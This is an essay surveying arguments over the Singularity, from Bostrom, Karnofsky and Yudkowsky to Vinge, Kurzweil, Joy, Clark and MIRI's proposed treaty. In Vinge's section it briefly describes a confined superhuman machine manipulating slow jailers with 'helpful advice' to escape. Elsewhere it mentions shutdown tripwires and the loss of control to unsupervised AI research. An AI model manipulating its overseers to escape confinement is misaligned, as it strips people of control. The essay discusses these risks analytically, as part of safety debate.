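Bostrom concluded that safety should come before speed whenever the two conflict, even though these figures seem to call for the greatest possible haste. A delay only postpones the start of something that could last for billions of years, while extinction cancels all of it. An existential risk, in his sense, is a risk of extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. If the settled galaxies would last a billion years, starting ten million years late would lose one per cent of that time. Raising the chance of ever starting by one percentage point would gain at least as much on average. Bostrom therefore held that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years, which is far longer than anyone could delay technology.

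He addressed this conclusion to "standard utilitarians", who want the greatest total well-being, regardless of when it occurs or who enjoys it. The conclusion depends on several of their assumptions. A life that never begins must count as a loss comparable to a death, although nobody exists to suffer it. Happiness a billion years from now must count as much as happiness today. And a one per cent chance of saving an enormous number of lives must be worth as much as the certainty of saving a hundredth of that number.

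Some of the assumptions are about the universe, such as that settling other stars is possible and that they are vacant. If other intelligent species already occupy most of the universe, human extinction leaves much less of it empty. *Astronomical Waste* (Peter, 2007), a post on a stock-market investor's blog, suggested that people who had not thought carefully about why we see no aliens might overestimate the chance that the universe is mostly occupied. Peter thought the argument should move anyone whose ethics were not completely selfish or very parochial.

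Someone who counts only people already alive would accept much less delay for the sake of safety. About six billion people were alive when Bostrom wrote, so one percentage point of extinction risk meant an average loss of 60 million existing lives, as many as are lost in 400 days at 150,000 deaths a day. If the new machine really would put an end to death, removing a point of risk would therefore justify a delay of about thirteen months, rather than ten million years. Such a person could still favour safety first. If ten years of research cut the risk by twenty points, it would save far more living people than would die during the delay. But she would have to weigh the delay against the reduction in risk each time, whereas Bostrom's utilitarian would not, because any realistic delay is far shorter than ten million years. Bostrom himself thought that utilitarians who count only existing people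 should accept no more than a modified version of his conclusion.

Later writers have mostly kept the half of the paper about extinction. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that they commonly use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand into space, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay. In either sense, the idea covers every danger to humanity's survival, so it gives a reason to track asteroids as well as to study AI. The choice between them depends on where the next dollar would reduce the risk most. Shulman observed that it was fairly clear how money could reduce the risk from asteroids, and that someone who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely enough could reasonably put asteroids first.

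### The argument as an appeal for money

The Institute's supporters took this reasoning to donors who wanted the greatest expected benefit to humanity for each dollar. In the winter of 2010 to 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans offered to match gifts to the Institute up to a total of $125,000. According to the appeal, machines might set off an intelligence explosion, for better or worse, and work on a good outcome was an extraordinary chance to make a difference.

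Several of these donors also asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, to look at the Institute. GiveWell (2010) saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion, but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for a donor. It was hard to say what a gift would buy. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he would like to see tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He conceded that it was hard to value such tools, because nobody knew how soon anyone would need them. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that this was exactly his issue. Tallinn had defended the importance of the problem, but Karnofsky was asking why work on it could not wait until people knew what kind of machine they had to make safe.

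The Institute's own activities did not clarify the answer. When Karnofsky (2011) asked for a list of everything it was doing, the first item was a plan by its president, Michael Vassar, to assemble a panel of experts to interpret research on popular subjects such as diet. People who learn to weigh evidence about nutrition may also reason better about AI, but a donor who had given because time was short might have expected more direct work on AI.

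In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument for the Institute's central fear, that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would very probably be a disaster. He had to construct the argument himself, starting with someone building such an AI and moving from there to a probable hard takeoff. Goertzel accepted that advanced AI carried risks, possibly including extinction, but he rejected the Institute's much stronger claim.

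Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, tried to fill the gap with *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), written with Anna Salamon. They reviewed the evidence for three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that there is then a good chance of an intelligence explosion leading to vastly superhuman AI, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits. They concluded that people should work to make a controlled explosion more likely. Unlike Yudkowsky's texts of 2000, the paper's argument did not depend on AI arriving by a particular year. A substantial chance of its arrival within ninety years was enough, provided that the safety work might take that long.

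### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky's 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy, but he thought the Institute's case for its own work skipped important steps and made major unjustified assumptions. As he understood it, the Institute argued that there was some chance a machine vastly more intelligent than people would arrive within 20 to 100 years, so people needed a theory of how to make such a machine friendly. He thought the Institute's arguments would make a catastrophe more likely if people accepted them.

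Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the Institute had a formal argument that its machine's goals were friendly, and that a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if someone then switched the machine on. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, or translated the right ones badly into mathematics, or the machine might have false beliefs about the world that went unnoticed until it had already changed much of it. He quoted Wei Dai, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, who compared the problem to cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to be mistaken. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them as they go. By the Institute's own account, even a small error could be fatal,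 which would leave no chance to correct it.

This objection rests on the Institute's own pessimism, because the harder it is to make the machine safe, the less anyone should trust a team that claims to have done so. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for putting the chance of disaster at 90 per cent, but a supporter of the plan who put it at 50 per cent would still have to explain why anyone should switch the machine on.

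Karnofsky's alternative was to build tools rather than agents. Google Maps calculates the best route, displays it, and leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would make the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in almost any software, and he pointed out that practically all the software of the time could run as a tool. A very intelligent tool could help people solve the problem of friendliness, and so make the Institute's earlier work unnecessary. Yet the Institute had published almost nothing on the idea. Muehlhauser and Salamon had discussed a machine that only answers questions, but Karnofsky thought they and the paper they cited assumed such a machine would be an agent shut in a box.

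He also considered the reply that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power over everyone else. He said that such a builder would be ignoring the ordinary advice to test a machine before letting it act, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendliness that slowed the project down. The remedy would be to prevent people from launching unsafe agents, and a theory of friendliness would be little help with that. This is another form of Legg's objection, and it is the hardest one for anyone who wants to do the research first and leave its adoption to others.

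Karnofsky separately objected to an argument from some supporters, who told him that even an infinitesimal chance of success would justify a donation when so much was at stake. Philosophers know a version of this reasoning as Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with an unimaginably large benefit. You don't believe him, but however small a chance you give his story, he can name a benefit large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Someone who reasons this way can be made to pay anyone who tells a good enough story. Karnofsky noted that prominent people at the Institute also rejected the argument, and thought that people should support it only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. He thought it lacked both strengths, and that withholding money would probably serve its mission better at the time than giving more.

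### The replies, and what changed by 2016

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with much of it. He told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Before giving his full reply, he commented under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* to argue for only "one small point", that the organisation was undergoing comprehensive changes. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he later made the Institute more professional and improved its reputation with donors.

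Yudkowsky replied separately about tools and disputed that they were such a simple solution. The weakness in the comparison with Google Maps is that a driver can check a route, because she knows what roads are and will notice if it leads into a lake, but people can't check a DNA sequence in the same way when a far more intelligent system recommends it as a cure for cancer. They depend on the system to report side effects, and it can select which ones to report only if it has some model of what people care about, so part of the problem of friendliness returns. Karnofsky's proposal still has an advantage, since people can refuse to follow bad advice and learn from the refusal.

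By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell and had made the risks of advanced AI one of its priorities. In an account of how his views had changed, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the Institute's supporters he had met seemed to rest their case on the infinitesimal chance, and that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with them was over how to handle such chances. His own case for prioritising AI risk did not depend on them. That year he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, within twenty years, AI would transform society as much as the Industrial Revolution had. A funder who believes that has an ordinary reason to spend money on the problem, and can compare it with other causes without appealing to the number of people who might one day live around other stars.

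Karnofsky had mainly changed his mind about how much people could usefully do about the danger in advance. GiveWell had accepted in 2010 that the stakes were enormous, and in 2012 he already believed that a very powerful machine could be dangerous. Open Philanthropy later funded the organisation he had once advised donors not to support, giving it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

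### Dropping the word

That organisation had previously been called the Singularity Institute. In December 2012 it sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a separate body, and agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name in January. It also reported market research in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and advised a general name because an organisation's activities may change. The Institute had moved its rationality training to another charity, the Center for Applied Rationality, and meant to concentrate on technical research. In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a supporter welcomed the change because "Singularity" had "pretty much lost its meaning".

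The Institute did not cite doubt about the intelligence explosion as a reason for changing its name. Its mission remained to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. But it now wanted to recruit mathematicians and computer scientists, who could work on the problem without joining a movement or accepting a date for the Singularity. The new name now also appears in accounts of earlier years. In the later book version of Yudkowsky's posts, his younger self declares in 2001 that "MIRI will start coding", twelve years before anyone called it that.

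The sense of urgency continued after the change of name. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records a discussion that October in which Karnofsky asked Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who was doing what. Muehlhauser described workshops, grant applications and a colleague's work on the mathematics of probability and proof. Yudkowsky said that he needed to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI "as quickly as possible", and that he might put the first draft on Facebook.

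## The case for preparing for a change that cannot be stopped

Safety researchers who want to finish their work before anyone builds a superhuman machine need the builders to wait. Other writers on the Singularity think the builders won't, because competition or the general momentum of technology will produce such machines whatever any one government or company decides. These writers advise people on how to prepare. Since most people will never work on AI, this advice has a wider audience than the demands for speed or safety, including students, investors, company founders and finance ministers.

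### Why Vinge thought a ban would fail

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought work toward it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation gives its owner an advantage in trade, war or even art, so a law against such advances merely ensures that someone else gets them first. The only such law he cites is the ban in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* on making a machine "in the form of the mind of man".

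Vinge accepted that the Singularity might be impossible. In that case, he expected the steady improvement of computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work. If the Singularity was possible, he thought legislators could not prevent it.

Vinge made a similar argument against the precautions of Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler wanted to confine superhuman machines, physically or with built-in rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoner. If a jailer took one minute to read a message, the prisoner would have almost two years to plan the next one, and would eventually find "helpful advice" that set him free. Vinge thought that rules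 strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

This reasoning is strongest against a ban by one country while others continue. It is weaker in the case Vinge describes, where every government is afraid, because frightened governments have sometimes agreed to limits and inspected one another. The United States and the Soviet Union did so with nuclear missiles, but Vinge did not discuss inspection.

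### Making people cleverer too

Vinge thought that even if people could not prevent the Singularity, they could still influence how it started. He proposed more work on "intelligence amplification", the use of computers to extend human minds. He thought this would probably be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because it started from the human brain, in which the hardest problems were already solved. He guessed that even in 1993, a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces could matter as much as work on AI, though he did not want less money for AI.

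He listed projects that an ordinary computer science department could start:

- programs that combine a person's intuition with a machine's calculation on difficult search problems
- tools that merge an artist's judgement with computer graphics
- chess tournaments open to teams of a person and a computer
- access to networks away from a desk
- decision-support systems that the user guides as much as they inform the user
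- software that makes a group more effective than its members
- the use of the whole Internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought was advancing fastest

More ambitious projects would connect computers to living tissue. Vinge thought a link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who would otherwise have to choose words from menus. He also suggested experiments in which an animal embryo's brain would develop with access to simulated neural structures.

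Most of the cheaper projects would have been useful even if no Singularity ever came. The chess proposal also shows that amplification of this kind keeps people involved only while they have something to contribute. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played a match in León, Spain, in which both players consulted computers, and for some years a good team of human and computer could beat a program playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

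Vinge had hoped to find clearly safer routes to the Singularity, and admitted that he had not. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person. Vinge was sure only that people should consider projects to amplify human intelligence and that these might provide more options. The projects would also bring the Singularity closer, as he intended.

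### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil called the acceleration behind his forecasts the law of accelerating returns. He expected it to outlast any single technology, because a new method replaces each one that reaches its limits, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He argued that computing power had kept growing on much the same curve through wars and economic depressions, which suggests that no single decision affects that growth very much.

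Ray Kurzweil's claim that this century would bring 20,000 years of progress follows from a pace that doubles every decade. If we count each decade at the pace it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the second 40 and the third 80. The ten decades add up to 20,460 years.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine must answer typed questions so well that a judge takes it for a person. He estimated that imitating a human brain would take 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He allowed the remaining years for learning how the brain works and writing the software.

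He set the Singularity itself at 2045. By then, he calculated, $1,000 would buy a computer that performs 10²⁶ calculations per second, the same as ten billion human brains combined. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, it could buy a billion of these computers each year, adding a billion times as much machine intelligence as all the human intelligence that existed when he was writing.

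A smooth curve has no natural breaking point, so the second date depends on which multiple of human intelligence Kurzweil chose. On his figures, the computing that $1,000 buys grows tenfold every two and a half years. If he had chosen a million instead of a billion, the same trend would have put the Singularity in about 2037 or 2038. The calculation also treats more computing as more intelligence, which is right only if software improves as fast as hardware.

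*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Kurzweil expected people to merge with computers through nanotechnology and brain-computer interfaces rather than be left behind by them. This makes the first of his priorities, staying alive until then, more important. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), he and the physician Terry Grossman described three "bridges" to a much longer life. Existing medicine and good habits would keep readers alive until biotechnology could slow ageing, and biotechnology would keep them alive until nanotechnology could rebuild the body. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and will be 97 in 2045, reported taking 250 pills a day.

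For someone who believes this forecast, living one more year may matter far more than it otherwise would, because ageing may become curable in that year. But the belief isn't evidence that any particular pill works, so an expensive regimen still needs evidence of its own. Exercising and not smoking are good advice whatever the forecast.

In a March 2001 essay, Ray Kurzweil advised investors to stop projecting the future in a straight line, because doing so undervalues companies whose technology improves exponentially. Technology shares had been falling for a year by then, so a reliable trend in computing power evidently does not produce one in share prices. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept his predicted dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. He expected machines to replace many kinds of work, so people would need new skills and stronger public support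 while they changed jobs. Someone who spent 2025 and 2026 retraining would have 18 years to use the new skill before 2045.

These three priorities help a person reach the Singularity in good condition, but they do not alter it. Kurzweil also made proposals for governments. In 2005, for example, he and the computer scientist Bill Joy called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop defences against dangerous natural and man-made viruses.

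Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, who had started the X Prize for technical achievements, founded Singularity University in 2008 with a curriculum based on the expectation of rapid change. It opened the next year at a NASA research centre in California. It was not accredited and gave no degrees. About 40 students attended the first summer course, which covered fields such as AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology. They worked in teams on projects that might help a billion people within ten years. The school also sold shorter courses to executives. Students could still have learned useful things about subjects such as cheap sensors or solar power even if they doubted that a Singularity was coming.

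### Urgency without a date

A forecast like Kurzweil's can fail by being late. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, found a way to argue for urgency without one. He had written a set of "Singularity Principles" for managing powerful technologies, and in Transpolitica's *The question of urgency*, he gives three reasons to adopt them immediately:

1. Nobody can rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches all human thinking abilities, by 2030. He finds some date before 2050 more credible.
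2. Even if AGI is 30 years away, changing the behaviour of powerful institutions may take that long. People knew about climate change for decades before they took significant action.
3. The principles would also help with biotechnology, nanotechnology and present AI.

Wood uses a thought experiment to explain why the date is so uncertain. Suppose experts agree on seven abilities that machines still lack, and researchers have a good idea for supplying one of them. The idea might fail, supply that one ability, or supply several at once because they turn out to depend on one another. Counting the missing abilities is therefore of little use in estimating the time left.

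He also counts sixteen ways to improve AI and considers combining them. He gives the correct number of possible pairs, 120, but says there are more than five thousand combinations of three when there are only 560. The mistake matters little to his argument, because he grants that many combinations may add nothing.

Wood compares AI researchers with Christopher Columbus, who thought Japan was about 3,700 kilometres west of the Canary Islands. Scholars who put the distance at nearly 20,000 kilometres were much closer to the truth, but they didn't expect a continent on the way either. Wood argues that, similarly, people who correctly think AGI is far off may still overlook an unexpected kind of AI that changes history first. The comparison is a good reason for humility about forecasts, but it is discouraging about preparation, because the people with most reason to prepare for Columbus's voyage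 lived in the Americas and didn't know he was coming.

Wood's second reason is the strongest, because it compares the time available with the time the work takes. If a town needs ten years to build a flood wall, and a great flood is equally likely to come in any of the next fifty years, the chance that the flood comes first is 20 per cent. Each year of delay adds two percentage points. Whether the town should start at once depends on the price of the wall and the damage a flood would do. Wood makes no such estimates for his principles, so his argument does not establish that "there is no time to lose". His third reason strengthens the case, because starting early has less downside when the work is useful anyway.

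### The executives who say it has begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* by writing that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The change he described was mild by Vinge's standards. He expected the Singularity to happen bit by bit, as people got used to each new ability and asked for the next. He also expected AI systems to produce new insights in 2026 and robots to do tasks in the physical world in 2027.

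Altman recommended first solving the alignment problem, which he described as making sure AI systems act towards what people really want over the long term. He gave social media feeds as an example of failure, because they are good at keeping people scrolling at the expense of what they would prefer on reflection. He then recommended making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country. He also wanted society to start discussing the limits on its use soon.

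In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that the Singularity had arrived. Kahn quotes him as saying that he had been waiting for it "my whole life" and that it would be "awesome for the world". Elon Musk, who heads Tesla, wrote in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, said on a Stanford podcast that humanity was in the "foothills" of the Singularity. The remarks Kahn quotes include no advice. Kahn adds that Musk and Altman have both talked about people eventually having to merge with computers, which they see as the only hope of controlling superintelligent machines. Vinge proposed something similar in 1993, but he was less sure that it would be safe.

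The founders of the payments company Stripe drew more practical conclusions. Patrick Collison, its chief executive, opened a company conference on 29 April by saying it was "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). In an August letter, he and his brother John told investors that the world had entered the Singularity on 1 January and that Stripe had been "operating on that basis" since. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) was the first report of the letter. The Collisons called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", and used it to mean an economic turning point that included a sharp rise in new companies.

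Stripe's figures showed such a rise. New sign-ups grew by 50 per cent in a year, and incorporations through its service for founding companies more than doubled. Stripe might simply have been winning customers from its competitors, but Kahn also cites an analysis of American census data in which one-person firms had increased by 20 per cent since 2025.

The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that the letter set two priorities, to speed up the adoption of AI across the economy and to make sure that AI gave people more control over their economic lives. The letter also argued that staying private would help Stripe keep to a long-term course in a less predictable world. Stripe was buying OpenRouter, which directs requests to different AI models, for a reported price of more than $7 billion. These are plausible decisions for a payments company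 with many new customers in AI. Its directors could have made all of them because of the sales figures, without deciding whether to call the cause a Singularity.

### Clark's advice to finance ministers

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. On 17 October 2026 he gave a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok, and he published the text in his newsletter (*Import AI 477*, Clark 2026). "The singularity is here," he told an audience of economists, bankers and officials, meaning that AI had begun to speed up science so much that people would struggle to follow it. Other researchers dispute that this has begun, but much of his advice would be worth considering even if the singularity were still some years away.

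Clark said that he had spent ten years urging governments to build electricity capacity and data centres, and that few had listened. He now expected a shortage of laboratories, robots and scientific instruments. UNESCO estimates that the world has about ten million scientists. If a billion AI scientists joined them, each human scientist would have a hundred to direct, and proposals for new drugs and materials would pile up faster than anyone could test them. He argued that governments should build laboratories now and shorten the route from a discovery to a clinic or factory.

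He illustrated the possible gains with one of Anthropic's economic models, in which AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and spreads quickly. In that scenario, annual US output reaches $44 trillion by 2030. Output was $30.77 trillion at the time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), so it would have to grow by more than 9 per cent a year.

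Poor countries cannot afford all of this preparation. In an interview with the editor of the IMF's magazine (Bhatt, *Bangkok*), Clark said that as finance minister of a low-income country he would not buy expensive power plants or data centres. He would spend a little on measuring how AI was changing the labour market and on work placements for graduates, and invest the rest in companies that supply AI, science and robotics. The minister would then learn early whether jobs were disappearing, and the country would earn something if the companies did well.

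Clark also asked for restraint. He wanted strict human oversight of AI in biology, and thought laboratories such as his own would have to limit how far AI conducted AI research without human supervision, or people could lose control of it. In the interview he said governments should require AI companies to disclose how they test and secure their systems, because regulators could use this information to write more specific rules. KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports that, at a panel the day before the lecture, he compared the industry to a Formula 1 race at night, perhaps without brakes, and said companies could not be the only ones making the decisions.

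His view of what people can change is therefore less fatalistic than Vinge's. In May he had given a lecture at Oxford, listed as HAI Lab's *Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not* (2026). NDTV reported that he cited international competition as a barrier to slowing AI down, and compared the lack of preparation for AI with the failure to prepare for pandemics. In Bangkok, however, he said that people needed to develop the technology slowly, "to pace or otherwise control its development", so he does not regard the speed of the change as fixed.

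Clark said in Bangkok that people had "a small number of years" in which to act. In the last newsletter issue before the lecture, he had moved up his best guess for when full recursive self-improvement would become possible, from 2028 to 2027. A laboratory that takes four years to build would miss that date but still be useful, because Clark expects the shortage of laboratories to hold science back after AI systems improve. But rules on how much AI research the systems may do unattended have to be in force before the systems can do it.

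### What people cannot leave to later machines

The early Singularitarians were content to let most other problems wait for a superhuman mind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse examine when it makes sense to wait. They ask readers to imagine the last century's technical progress compressed into a decade while human institutions speed up much less. At ten times the speed, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours.

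MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that such a decade would bring many "grand challenges" besides the risk of AI takeover. New weapons might appear, a small group might use AI to seize power, and people would have to decide what they owed to digital minds and who could claim resources in space. People can leave a challenge to superintelligent advisers if it arises after the advisers exist and good solutions are still available. MacAskill and Moorhouse identify three kinds of exception.

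Some challenges arrive before AI can help people meet them. For example, AI might help someone design a dangerous virus before it can help anyone stop one. Some opportunities also close early. Countries may find it easier to agree on how to share the resources of space before they know which of them will be able to reach those resources first. Finally, what people do now affects when they get superintelligent advice and whether they use it. A government whose officials have never worked with an AI adviser may ignore a good one or trust a bad one.

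This gives a practical test of which work cannot wait, which appeals to urgency often lack. A better theory of how galaxies form can wait for the machines, but a system for detecting new viruses probably cannot. The test depends on the expectation that trustworthy advisers will arrive, so someone who doubts that they will should leave much less work to them.

### How much preparation can change

Nobody can stop an earthquake, but preparation greatly affects how many people it kills. In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake killed at least 100,000 people in Haiti. The following month, an earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy and killed about 500 people. The Haitian earthquake struck close to the capital, which explains part of the difference, but Chile also enforced strict building codes. Vinge could therefore believe, without contradiction, that the Singularity was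 inevitable and that its initial conditions mattered.

Chilean engineers, however, knew what to prepare for because they had studied many earthquakes, whereas there has been no Singularity to study. The most dependable preparations are therefore those that help in many different futures, or in the years just before the change, which are easier to foresee. RAND, an American research organisation, reasoned similarly about national strategy. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473*, it advised the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is unknown.

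Competition limits preparation too. If no country can give up an advance because a rival would take it, none can accept a safety rule that delays its best systems by a year. Vinge recognised this when he argued that competition would defeat rules built into the machines. Anyone who accepts his case against a ban should expect countries to make only preparations that are cheap or bring them an advantage. They will build data centres and laboratories without much persuasion, but long safety tests would need an agreement with their rivals. Countries that could make and enforce such an agreement might also agree to slow down, and the change would then no longer be beyond anyone's control.

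For most people it hardly matters whether this kind of agreement is possible. A finance minister in a small country should prepare even if Washington and Beijing could halt AI development, because she can't make them do it. Altman and Clark are in a different position because their own companies are partly causing the change they describe. Clark acknowledged this when he introduced his lecture, calling himself both an agent and a narrator of what was happening in AI.

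Preparing for the Singularity can also make it arrive sooner. A country that builds data centres to be ready for powerful AI supplies computing power that helps create it, and a business that adopts AI early helps pay for the next model. People who expect the Singularity to go well will count this as a benefit. Those who fear it can still prepare by measuring changes in employment, strengthening defences against new viruses and requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, since these measures do little to speed up AI development.

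## The case for slowing it down

People who prepare for the Singularity mostly take its timing as given. Others think delaying it matters most. They often agree with those who want to hurry it that it may be close. In 2000, Yudkowsky concluded from this that he should build a superhuman mind before anyone built molecular weapons. That year the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared much the same weapons, concluded that people should build neither the weapons nor a superhuman mind.

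### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Joy was chief scientist of the computer manufacturer Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to a conversation with Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. Before that, he had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. Until 1999 he also expected chips to keep improving at their usual rate only until about 2010, but new work on molecular electronics persuaded him that this rate could continue for another thirty years. Computers in 2030 would then be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time, which he thought would be enough for an intelligent robot.

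In the 1980s, a forecast of this kind had the opposite effect on him. After reading Drexler's account of the abundance that nanotechnology would bring, he felt less pressed to solve present problems, because he saw no sense in staying up all night working if that future was coming anyway. When he reread the book more than ten years later, he was dismayed by how little he remembered of its long section on the dangers.

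Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, but he feared that a small group could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. He considered emigrating into space, which would leave most people behind, and building defensive nanomachines, which might attack the living world they were supposed to protect. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

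Joy thought people could not wait thirty years to act, because the last chance to assert control, which he called the "fail-safe point", would come well before the machines did. He took this lesson from the atomic bomb. Germany's defeat removed the original reason for building it, but the physicists carried on, and he thought their regular conferences on arms control began some fifteen years too late. He also warned that the final step to a self-replicating machine might be small and sudden, so people would have to stop while the danger still looked remote.

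Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which came before the 1972 international convention. The Americans had realised that such weapons, like software, were hard to invent but easy to copy. But the convention provided for no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after signing it. Joy knew that checking would be even harder for technologies with commercial uses. He expected companies to resist inspection of their secrets, and wanted engineers to adopt a code of ethics and report violations even if they suffered greatly for it.

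### The replies to Joy

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of the dangers and said he often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. He objected to giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, came from a general trend towards smaller devices across many unconnected projects. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise, while any company or country that obeyed it would commit "economic suicide". He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers could agree never to build a machine that copies itself in the natural environment, or could make each machine get its copying instructions from a central server, where they could be withheld.

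Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, disagreed with Joy about values as well. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chance of a worldwide agreement to relinquish the technologies at practically zero and compared a partial one to unilateral disarmament. He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster so that they had defences ready. He added that delay would prolong disease and death, and that he would not necessarily choose relinquishment even if it improved humanity's odds, because survival alone was not enough. Someone who ranks survival higher than More did can reject this last argument, but still has to answer the practical one.

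Two researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory also replied to Joy. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) accused him of "tunnel vision" for leaving out society. Forecasters in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear reactor in every home. Protests, regulation, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl then nearly halted the spread of nuclear power, and boycotts were starting to do the same to genetically modified crops.

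Brown and Duguid meant this to reassure people that society could restrain a technology without Joy's programme. It also weakens the replies of Kurzweil and More, because it shows that people have slowed profitable technologies before. But societies often react after an accident, and can do so only if the accident leaves them able to. Brown and Duguid saw little risk of a fatal first accident with robots, partly because they thought robots could not learn in any significant way. That assumption proved wrong over the next twenty-five years.

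### A halt by treaty

Yudkowsky had earlier doubted governments, but by 2025 he was asking them to shut AI down. His book with Nate Soares of MIRI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

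This claim applies to whoever builds the machine, whenever they build it, as long as the techniques remain similar. How soon this happens matters because it determines whether people will have better techniques by then. A halt of this kind has no fixed length, since it should last until someone knows how to proceed safely.

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which the United States and China would lead. According to MIRI's announcement, it would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. The limit on training avoids Joy's worst difficulty, because training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and inspectors could find those. The difficulty returns with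 the restriction on research, because a better method might achieve the same result with far fewer chips, and a researcher could memorise the method and take it to another country.

The team asked what governments should do if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 per cent, as some other experts believe, rather than asking readers to be certain of the book's thesis. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement also makes a milder claim than the book's title, calling catastrophe the most likely outcome. The report admits that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

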